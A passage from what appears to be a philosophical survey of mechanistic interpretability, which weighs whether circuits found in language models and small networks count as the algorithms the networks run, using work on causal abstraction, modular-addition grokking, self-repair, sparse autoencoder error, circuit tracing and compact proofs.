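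Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case and accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the amended version. But they think the simpler algorithm might explain more. For example, if a larger system treats the network's odd outputs as errors and tends to correct them, the simple algorithm describes the behavior that these corrections push the network towards. Simple algorithms may also better predict what a system will do next.

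They add that if the network runs the amended algorithm, storing 12 for 11 is what it should do. We can say it misrepresents the sum only if we take the simpler algorithm as the standard. Many philosophers hold that a state can't represent something unless it could also misrepresent it. Someone who says that these neurons represent a + b may therefore have to prefer a slightly inaccurate account of the network to an exact one.

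This seems to be the best argument so far that an approximate algorithm can be the one a network runs. It works well for a known exception such as 11. It is much weaker if nobody can say what the failures have in common, because they might come from a different procedure that usually gives the same answers.

### Matching internal states

Gauderis and colleagues borrow the standard of explanatory faithfulness from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). This standard compares the explanation's intermediate states with the network's, layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with the usual "behavioural" faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs.

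LIME fits a simple formula to a model's decisions, so it would give the same explanation for two networks that behaved identically, even if they worked differently inside. Geiger and colleagues describe LIME's measure of success as an approximate abstraction with only two variables, the input and the output.

An explanation can be explanatorily faithful and still fail the swap test. Suppose some neurons in the addition network hold a + b, but the rest of the network doesn't use them and computes its answer another way. Its internal states and outputs could then match the algorithm's on every ordinary input, but after a swap the output would remain 6. Comparing states wouldn't be enough to rule out this explanation, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably reject it because they also want its causal structure to match the network's at each stage.

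A network could also pass every swap test for S while its other layers did things that the algorithm doesn't include. The three steps about repeated names don't specify a state for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, so by the layer-by-layer standard they are at best a partial explanation, even if the network passes every swap test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every network has an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that this account is unique. They also think the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour requires a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. On this view, approximate circuits would be more or less close to a single correct account. The triviality objection casts doubt on whether there is only one.

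### The triviality objection

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if implementing an algorithm only requires some mapping between physical states and computational states, then implementation is trivial. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. For example, a stone warming in the sun is in a different physical state each minute. If we label its states in the first and third minutes "A" and those in the second and fourth "B", then by that standard the stone has carried out an algorithm that goes through the states A, B, A, B. We could label the stone's states to match any other sequence in the same way.

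The usual answer is that an algorithm also determines what would have happened with other inputs, and the labels don't specify that. David Chalmers therefore proposed that the algorithm's states must divide into parts, that each part must match a part of the physical system, and that the causal relations between the parts must match too. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise. It rules out the stone because four labels don't specify the result of any intervention.

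But causal requirements are not enough if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's summary, the theorem applies to any network that does a task correctly, is large enough to contain the variables of a given algorithm for that task, and roughly preserves information from layer to layer. Some mapping then makes that algorithm an exact abstraction of the network. If any mapping is allowed, every such network therefore implements every algorithm for its task.

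Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that shows how this can happen. It performs the task with two pairs of shapes by computing the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result, and nothing in it separately compares the second pair. Yet we can define "the second pair matches" as "the recorded result agrees with the final answer". This definition lets us translate the circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair separately, and interventions on that algorithm then correspond to operations on the circuit. But these operations are strange, because to change the result for the first pair, the experimenter has to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer, not just overwrite a value.

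To make an interchange intervention through a translation, the experimenter converts the neural network's state into new coordinates, replaces the value of one coordinate with its value from another input, and converts the result back. If the conversion is itself a powerful trained network, it can perform much of the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task. They trained flexible translations on these models and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the task. The models had learned nothing, so they can't have been running an algorithm for finding the indirect object. But Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in some of the experiments the translations were strikingly hard to find, and that even reversible networks with several layers failed to learn some that must exist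 according to the theorem.

The result with random weights is a serious problem for the view that high accuracy is sufficient evidence. An accuracy of 0.92 from swapping a group of neurons directly is better evidence than 1.00 from a translation that could have produced the answers by itself.

### Limiting the translations

Millière mentions two remedies. One is to permit only fairly simple translations, such as rotations and other linear transformations, together with some grouping of values. This has worked well in practice, and researchers have used linear methods to find variables involved in tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and syntax. When Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote their paper, they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded such a variable non-linearly.

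Some smaller networks use variables that a linear translation cannot capture. In one experiment, researchers trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction in their internal activity and its place in the sequence as a magnitude. If we allowed only linear translations, we would have to deny that these networks had variables that they plainly used. Geiger and colleagues do not require linearity in their theory because doing so might exclude meaningful structure.

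Tyler Millhouse's simplicity test is more flexible. In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), he compares rival computational interpretations of a system and prefers the one that the shortest program can compute. The test handles the recurrent networks better, because "direction for the symbol, magnitude for the position" is non-linear but short. It also counts against the interpretation of the stone, which needs a list of labels that grows every minute, and against a translation with a vast number of trained weights.

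Millhouse's criterion gives degrees of simplicity without a natural cutoff, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The criterion also cannot pick out the right level of description by itself. Reading a network as its own weights and operations needs no translation, so if we considered only the length of the mapping, we would always choose that reading. The criterion is more useful for choosing between algorithms that are about equally detailed, such as one that discards repeated names and one that parses the sentence.

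Millière's other remedy, which he considers more important, is to require the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions and the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend the same idea with the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would suggest that the child had learned something narrower. In a similar test on language models, researchers located the variables behind a judgement about whether a price lies between two numbers. They then used these variables to predict how the models would do on variants of the task, such as one with the price in Turkish lira.

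The theorem holds even if a translation generalizes, because for any set of inputs specified in advance, including unfamiliar ones, some contrived translation will fit them all. But a researcher has to find a translation using the inputs available, and one that merely reproduces the right answers for those has no obvious reason to work for others. If a translation keeps working on new inputs, the most likely explanation is that it picks out something the network itself uses. This is strong evidence, though not proof, and it covers only the kinds of new input tried.

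Geiger, Harding and Icard don't use these restrictions to define implementation. They are inclined to accept even a contrived translation, because it gives an experimenter control over the system, at least in principle. They use simple translations and generalization to help separate good explanations from merely true ones. This position is consistent, but it makes implementation very easy to achieve. If every network that does a task implements every algorithm for it, then "the algorithm the network runs" can only mean the one that explains the network best, and that depends partly on what people want to predict. Millière wants to make a stronger claim about language models, so he needs to include the restrictions in the test for implementation. He then has to accept that simplicity and generalization come in degrees, which brings back some of the grey area that Futrell and Mahowald describe.

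The triviality objection is weak against the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from one sentence to another unchanged, so no elaborate translation could have produced the change in the predicted name.

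## What the unexplained part contains

Whether a circuit counts as the network's algorithm depends partly on what it leaves out. If the residual is noise, a realist about patterns can say the circuit describes the pattern and the rest is scatter around it, and a minimalist idealizer can say the rest makes no difference. If the residual contains further mechanism, the circuit is incomplete and may also be wrong about the parts it describes, because a component that seems to do a job alone may share it with others. The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit is compatible with both possibilities.

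"Noise" is a slightly odd word for the residual, because a trained network usually involves no randomness. Given the same input on the same hardware, it computes the same internal values every time, so anyone with the weights can calculate the residual exactly. People who call it noise seem to mean that the leftover values don't help with the task and have no description shorter than a full list of them. Researchers can remove the residual to see whether the network gets worse, or try to predict the residual from something simple, such as a weighted sum of the network's activity. They can also look for a shorter description of it, as Brown did with what Jones took for noise. These checks can give different results. For example, a mechanism that serves some other task would have a short description, but removing it would not hurt performance on the task under study.

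### Modular addition

The clearest evidence that the unexplained part is noise comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorized the training pairs but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

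The network solves the task with trigonometry. It turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called a frequency, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Its later layers then combine the two inputs with the standard identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, each possible answer c receives a logit that includes cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

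A single frequency would not separate the right answer from wrong ones very well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost one full turn of the circle. The network therefore uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

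A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. To find out what the other 5% does, Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits as a sum of waves and deleted every wave except the 40 that belong to the key frequencies. The test loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer less probability, fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. They also did the reverse at a slightly earlier point in the network, removing only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

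The 70% improvement is tiny in absolute terms, because the network already gave the right answer a probability of more than 99.9999% before the deletion. But the deletion did no damage, so a minimalist idealizer can say that the deleted part made no difference to the answers. A realist about patterns can treat the 5% as scatter. Someone who insists that the exact logits define the algorithm has to include in it some variation that makes the network slightly worse at its task.

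The test looks less decisive in light of the same network's earlier history. While the network still relied on memory, the waves outside the key frequencies carried what it had memorized about the training pairs, so they were not noise. The trigonometric circuit then formed alongside that memory over a long period, during which the loss on new pairs with only the key frequencies kept began to fall before the ordinary test loss did. Deleting the other waves therefore helped with new pairs, even though those waves still contained a mechanism that worked for the training pairs alone. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) later removed most of that mechanism. A residual can therefore be harmful on the inputs a researcher tests and still be useful on others.

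The result also doesn't carry over to every similar task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the same analysis to networks trained on modular subtraction. With only the key frequencies kept, the loss was about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for addition but 0.71 for subtraction, much worse than the intact subtraction network's loss. Several frequencies that did not qualify as key also mattered. Subtraction differs from addition only by a sign, so this is a strong reason not to assume that whatever falls below a threshold is noise.

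The way a network is trained can change how much of its mechanism lies outside its leading frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated the check on networks that add modulo 31, ranking frequencies by first-layer weights and keeping or removing the top ones. A network trained with a standard learning rule and one trained with a modified rule both relied on a small set of frequencies, but the second spread its reliance over more frequencies. Keeping the same number of frequencies in both would have discarded more working mechanism from the network trained with the modified rule.

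### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in the indirect-object task, the model's score dropped by only about 5%, because the backup name movers took over. The simpler circuit that omitted these backups had come within 0.1 of the full model's score. Even a very small residual can therefore contain a whole group of heads with a role in the task, which one could easily mistake for noise.

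Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It isn't limited to GPT-2 small's name movers, since ablating a whole layer can trigger compensation in later layers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation to explain why self-repair misleads people who test one component at a time. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to have made no difference. To see that it did, one has to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit.

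Vaidyanathan and colleagues do something similar with attention heads. They replace the outputs of some heads with those from an altered sentence, and hold other, later heads at their original values so that the later heads can't compensate. They average the result over many choices of which heads to replace and which to hold fixed.

| Heads | Effect when the rest can compensate | Effect with compensation restricted |
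|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups look about five times as important as the name movers by the usual measure, but restricting compensation reverses the order. A circuit built from the usual scores might have left the name movers in the unexplained part.

Faithfulness has the same blind spot, since it measures only what a circuit can do alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add a score they call "kill", which measures how far the intact network depends on the circuit:

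kill = (intact − circuit patched) / (intact − everything patched)

"Circuit patched" is the score when the circuit's heads take their values from the altered sentence and the rest of the network runs as usual. In the imaginary network with two identical circuits, each circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0.

The two scores also rank circuits differently in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared several methods of finding circuits on five tasks in each of three models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method, JuntaLearner, looks for heads whose removal does damage, while Matryoshka Attribution looks for heads that perform well when everything else is patched. Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations of task and model, but JuntaLearner scored better on kill in twelve. Each method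 did better on the score closest to what it optimizes, so the comparison is better evidence of how much sufficiency and necessity differ than of which method is superior.

A high kill score can also mislead. If a circuit includes heads that the network uses for everything, removing it will ruin many other tasks too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average damage to the other tasks to get a "net" score. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, one established method matched the best kill scores in four of the five tasks but had a negative net score in three. In those three cases, removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the task it was supposed to explain. These experiments cover only attention heads, so all three scores could still miss mechanisms in the MLPs.

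Whether backup heads count against the circuit depends on which claim its defender wants to keep. The list of heads was incomplete without them, so a sceptic is right that a sufficient set of components need not be the mechanism. A minimalist could still omit the backups if they were idle whenever the name movers worked, but patching the backups alone also lowers the score, which suggests that they aren't idle. The three-step procedure is easier to defend, because the backups copy the remaining name and so carry out its third step by another route. Finding these heads in the residual therefore adds to the algorithm's implementation without refuting it, unless the algorithm also specifies which heads perform the third step, in which case an intervention on the name movers would show it to be wrong.

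### The error of sparse autoencoders

Many recent circuits consist of learned features instead of heads, and a different kind of residual comes with them. It is the part of the network's activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce:

error = actual activity − reconstruction

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether this error has structure. They recorded about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. On the remaining activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance (its R²), depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict, with an R² between 70% and 95%.

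Some sufficiently complicated formula would predict all of the error, since the error is a fixed function of the activity. The result is informative because such a simple formula does so well, which suggests that an autoencoder consistently misses certain directions in the activity. Engels and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the reconstructions are merely too small. If they were, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly the same way as the activity, but the two were only moderately aligned. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

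Engels and colleagues report that about half of the error is predictable. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this should not be read as half of the total variance, because the R² is an average over dimensions that vary by different amounts. The survey adds that predictable error may not consist of interpretable features.

The part of the error that the linear map can't predict looks more like noise, at least by some measures. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, those trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and the features they found were somewhat harder to interpret. But the unpredictable part fails the removal test for noise. A model gets worse at predicting text when it runs on an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of its real activity, and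 adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

A longer list of features might not get rid of it. The survey reports a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features on the list. This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. However long the list gets, the formula never goes below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the autoencoders anyone has trained, and a better method might get under it. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimates a similar floor separately for each layer, and relates how autoencoders scale to the shape of the activity they have to reproduce.

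Shape could matter because an autoencoder's features are straight directions, while some of the quantities a network uses may lie along curves. The survey mentions a network that represents a count of characters along a curve. An autoencoder has to approximate the curve with many short straight sections, and it may do so badly because it can use only a few features at a time. If this accounts for much of the floor, the residual contains mechanism that the autoencoder's features are poorly suited to describe. However, the survey notes that curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent floor.

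The size of the unexplained share is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic split a model's activity for a concept into a small part, chosen for its effect on the words the model is likely to produce, and a remainder. The small part held 6% to 7% of the variance. According to the survey, swapping it for another concept's small part brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one place in a network had almost no effect on the output after the first token, yet an autoencoder used 593 features to represent it.

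An autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance could therefore have captured nearly everything the model uses or very little of it. A realist about patterns would conclude from the linear map that the list of features was not the best available description, much as Brown's rule improved on Jones's. A Galilean idealizer can welcome the same result as a correction to a rough first model, but the apparent floor is a reason to doubt that such corrections will close the gap.

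### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a "replacement model" in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to trace whole circuits through learned features. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the paper.

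A model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't much use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error node at every token and layer, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement then reproduces the original model perfectly on the prompt being studied. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms differ between inputs.

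The perfect match is true by construction, so it is not evidence for the features. Error nodes work like the list of wrong dots that corrects the stripe rule, and they contain many numbers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for Qwen3-8B that uses 360 features per token. The model has 36 layers with 4,096 numbers in the stream at each, so correcting the transcoder takes 147,456 numbers per token.

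Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the explanation depends on the error nodes with two scores. The replacement score follows the paths of influence from the input to the output, and gives the share that passes only through features. The completeness score gives the share of the influence arriving at each point that comes from features and not from errors. The survey reports both for the 18-layer model, next to the figures for an older method that trains a separate transcoder for every layer:

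| | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 steps |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 steps |

Most of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 seems to come from shorter paths, which have fewer places for an error to enter. If features carry 78% of the influence at each step, then after 3.7 steps they carry 0.78^3.7, or about 40%. With 80% per step and 2.3 steps, they carry about 60%. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores, and in both cases each step loses about a fifth of the influence.

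Results from 2026 are mixed. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for this kind of work, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. On the larger Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues got higher scores on both measures than rival ways of training a transcoder. But their transcoder still leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained on average, and this share varies widely between layers. When every layer had the same number of features, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last. Letting the method move features to the difficult layers lowered the share there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and made the last nine layers worse.

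Tracing influence through the original neurons avoids error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of these neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. But such a graph is far too large for anyone to read.

 The error nodes thus measure a shortcoming of the transcoder's vocabulary, and the network itself contains no such parts.

The error nodes still carry real influence. Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features and kept the errors as extra nodes. The survey reports that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit depended on a part nobody had interpreted. Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

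Error nodes are therefore not noise by the removal test. A path that runs only through features can still correctly describe one route by which the model reached its answer, which is enough for someone who regards the graph as an abstraction. The claim that the graph is the model's algorithm for that prompt is harder to defend, because the algorithm would have to include thousands of corrections with no stated role.

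### Compact proofs

Researchers running removal tests can try only some inputs and some combinations of components, whereas a proof can cover all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned to output the largest of several numbers. They used explanations of these transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

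One can always prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input. If the input is four numbers, each from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can check from the weights that larger numbers always get more attention and that copying works for each number, without trying every combination. If the explanation is poor, the proof is still valid, but the accuracy it guarantees will be low, perhaps zero.

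The parts of a network that an explanation treats as noise limit what a proof can guarantee. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead of its nearest rival by 5, and 100 unexplained terms each add between −0.1 and 0.1 to that lead. If the terms are independent and spread evenly over that range, their sum will typically be around 0.6 in either direction, so the right answer is safe. But a proof that uses only the range of each term has to allow for all 100 being −0.1 at once, which would total −10, so it can guarantee nothing. A better guarantee requires examining how the terms combine, which makes the proof longer.

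Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. They found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. A key obstacle they identified was that errors without apparent structure accumulated.

The same obstacle appears when researchers look for the worst combination of removals. The survey describes a 2026 method by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues that splits a network's weights into small components. The method trains these components so that any combination of those marked unimportant for an input should be removable. Even after this training, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

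People who think the residual is noise can reply that such combinations never occur in ordinary use, and that a bound is loose more because the proof is conservative than because of how the network behaves. This is fair if the claim is about typical inputs. But a compact proof limits how far the description can be wrong, as the rules for floating-point addition do. Most circuits come with no such limit, and merely assuming that the unexplained terms cancel does not provide one.

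Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks similar to the modular-addition network in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Given two rearrangements of five objects, their networks learned to output the result of doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements make 14,400 pairs. Their explanation led to a proof that ran about three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of such networks had produced no useful guarantee, even though ablations had seemed to support them.

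For those 45%, whatever the explanation leaves out can make at most one answer in twenty wrong, even if it isn't noise. This is close to the best evidence a minimalist idealizer could have. For the other networks, the bound is weak. They may follow the explanation but have unexplained terms that are too large to bound with little computation, or they may do something else. We can't tell which from the bound alone.

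## Whether the same circuit is found again and holds on new inputs

If a circuit correctly describes a network's algorithm, researchers using different methods should find the same algorithm, and it should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it. A summary of the network's behaviour only has to fit the data it was based on.

A circuit can fail one of these tests and still be right, so the reasons for failures matter as much as how often they happen. Two methods may disagree because one of them is poor, or because the network has redundant parts and each method found different ones. A circuit may fail on new inputs because the network handles those inputs differently, in which case the circuit could still be right about the old ones.

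### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network so small that they could try every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. They ran every subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own and found 85 that did the task perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found 45,543 consistent readings in all, an average of 536 per circuit.

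One neuron can have two readings. Suppose that a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if we count any output above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only outputs above 1.5. Both readings fit its activity perfectly. We could also say that the neuron counts the true inputs, which would explain why both readings work. Méloux and colleagues allowed only readings with two values, so some of their rival interpretations may be partial views of a more detailed one.

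They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to neurons that carry it out. They tested two algorithms for XOR on this network. Both passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons. The triviality objection relies on elaborate translations that can do the computation themselves. The translations here only label patterns of activity as 0 or 1, so a rule against elaborate translations would not obviously exclude them.

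Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for the algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because less of the network was unused. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that reproduced those layers' computation.

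These totals overstate how many different algorithms there are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. When searching for circuits, they also test only whether a subset of the network can do the task alone, not whether the full network relies on it. In the imaginary network with two identical circuits, either circuit would pass, and so would any version of either with a harmless extra connection. But neither problem accounts for the two algorithms that both passed every swap.

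Méloux and colleagues conclude that having several explanations may be no problem if an explanation only has to support prediction and control. But if there should be just one, they think the field's present criteria are not enough. Preferring the sparsest circuit doesn't help much, because one extra neuron doesn't make a rival circuit wrong. They suggest stricter causal tests that also account for the parts a circuit leaves out, and explanations that satisfy several criteria at once. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable, much as classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They admit that language models may differ from tiny networks, but think someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

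A sceptic would expect this result, since many summaries can fit the same data. Dennett can accept it too, because he allows several real patterns in the same data, and an idealizer who uses multiple models can keep several circuits for different jobs. But in Dennett's example, Jones and Brown see different patterns because they trade off effort and error differently, whereas these explanations all do the same job without error. Someone who accepts them all can say that the network implements each of the algorithms, as Geiger, Harding and Icard would, but would need a further reason to call one of them *the* algorithm.

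### Different circuits with the same effects

Finding many circuits matters less if they all implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, which takes the same steps whatever the words are. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and a fifth, the control, used a natural mix. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes. Three runs for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

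The circuits looked rather different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 39% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 37%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher who compared only the lists of connections could conclude that a model copies rare and common words in different ways.

Further tests gave little support for that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections they had classed as specific to one band and added them to the core that all conditions shared. Accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that worked about equally well on each other's test data. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close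 at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits. The shared core was rich in previous token heads and induction heads, which researchers already knew to be involved in copying.

They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and almost as often between bands as within them. This is weaker evidence, because a state taken from late in the computation may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

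Failing to find a difference means little unless the tests can detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring the model to copy from the prompt and the other to answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests then showed a difference in both function and structure.

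The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but those found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They did not test for differences between single features or between positions in the prompt.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two networks without needing to know the algorithm of either. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for a pair of models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each model's internal states resemble those of its own variants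 more than those of the other model's variants. The pair scores close to 1 if the resemblance doesn't help identify which model a variant came from, and 0 if each model always resembles its own variants more.

The method was tested on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 10. The test used six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks generated for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

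Sun and Toneva then compared models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13. The method depends on knowing the circuit in advance. If a circuit omits its backup heads, altering the components outside it may change the mechanism that the variants are supposed to share.

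Someone who believes that networks implement algorithms can reasonably accept these results, because an algorithm can have many implementations, and two circuits with different connections may carry out the same one. But if another run of the same method would have chosen other connections that worked equally well, it is too strong to claim that these particular connections are the mechanism. A realist about patterns can concede this too, since what recurs across the runs may be real even if the list of connections from a single run is partly accidental.

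### The clock, the pizza and what they share

The score of 0.43 for different sorting procedures suggests another difficulty, which is that sorting upwards and sorting downwards can count as the same procedure or as different ones, depending on what "same" means. Modular addition raises this issue in trained networks too.

The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles, much as one moves the hand of a clock, and in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the "clock". They described other networks that use a procedure they called the "pizza". It begins by adding the two points on the circle, and a standard identity gives the result:

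cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sines work the same way. The combined point therefore lies along half the total angle, or directly opposite, and later steps can recover the full angle from it. But its distance from the centre depends on a − b, which has nothing to do with the sum. For one frequency, the contributions to the logit of an answer c are, up to a constant factor:

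clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With a modulus of 113 and frequency k = 1, the clock gives the right answer the same contribution for 50 + 50 and 78 + 22, which both equal 100. The pizza's contribution for 78 + 22 is only about 1.4% of its contribution for 50 + 50, because 78 and 22 lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and almost cancel out. Networks can compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that cancel at one frequency usually don't at another. An experimenter can tell the two procedures apart by keeping the sum fixed and varying the difference between the two numbers.

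In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that such networks nevertheless share one abstract algorithm, which they called the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem says that a set of remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency still narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

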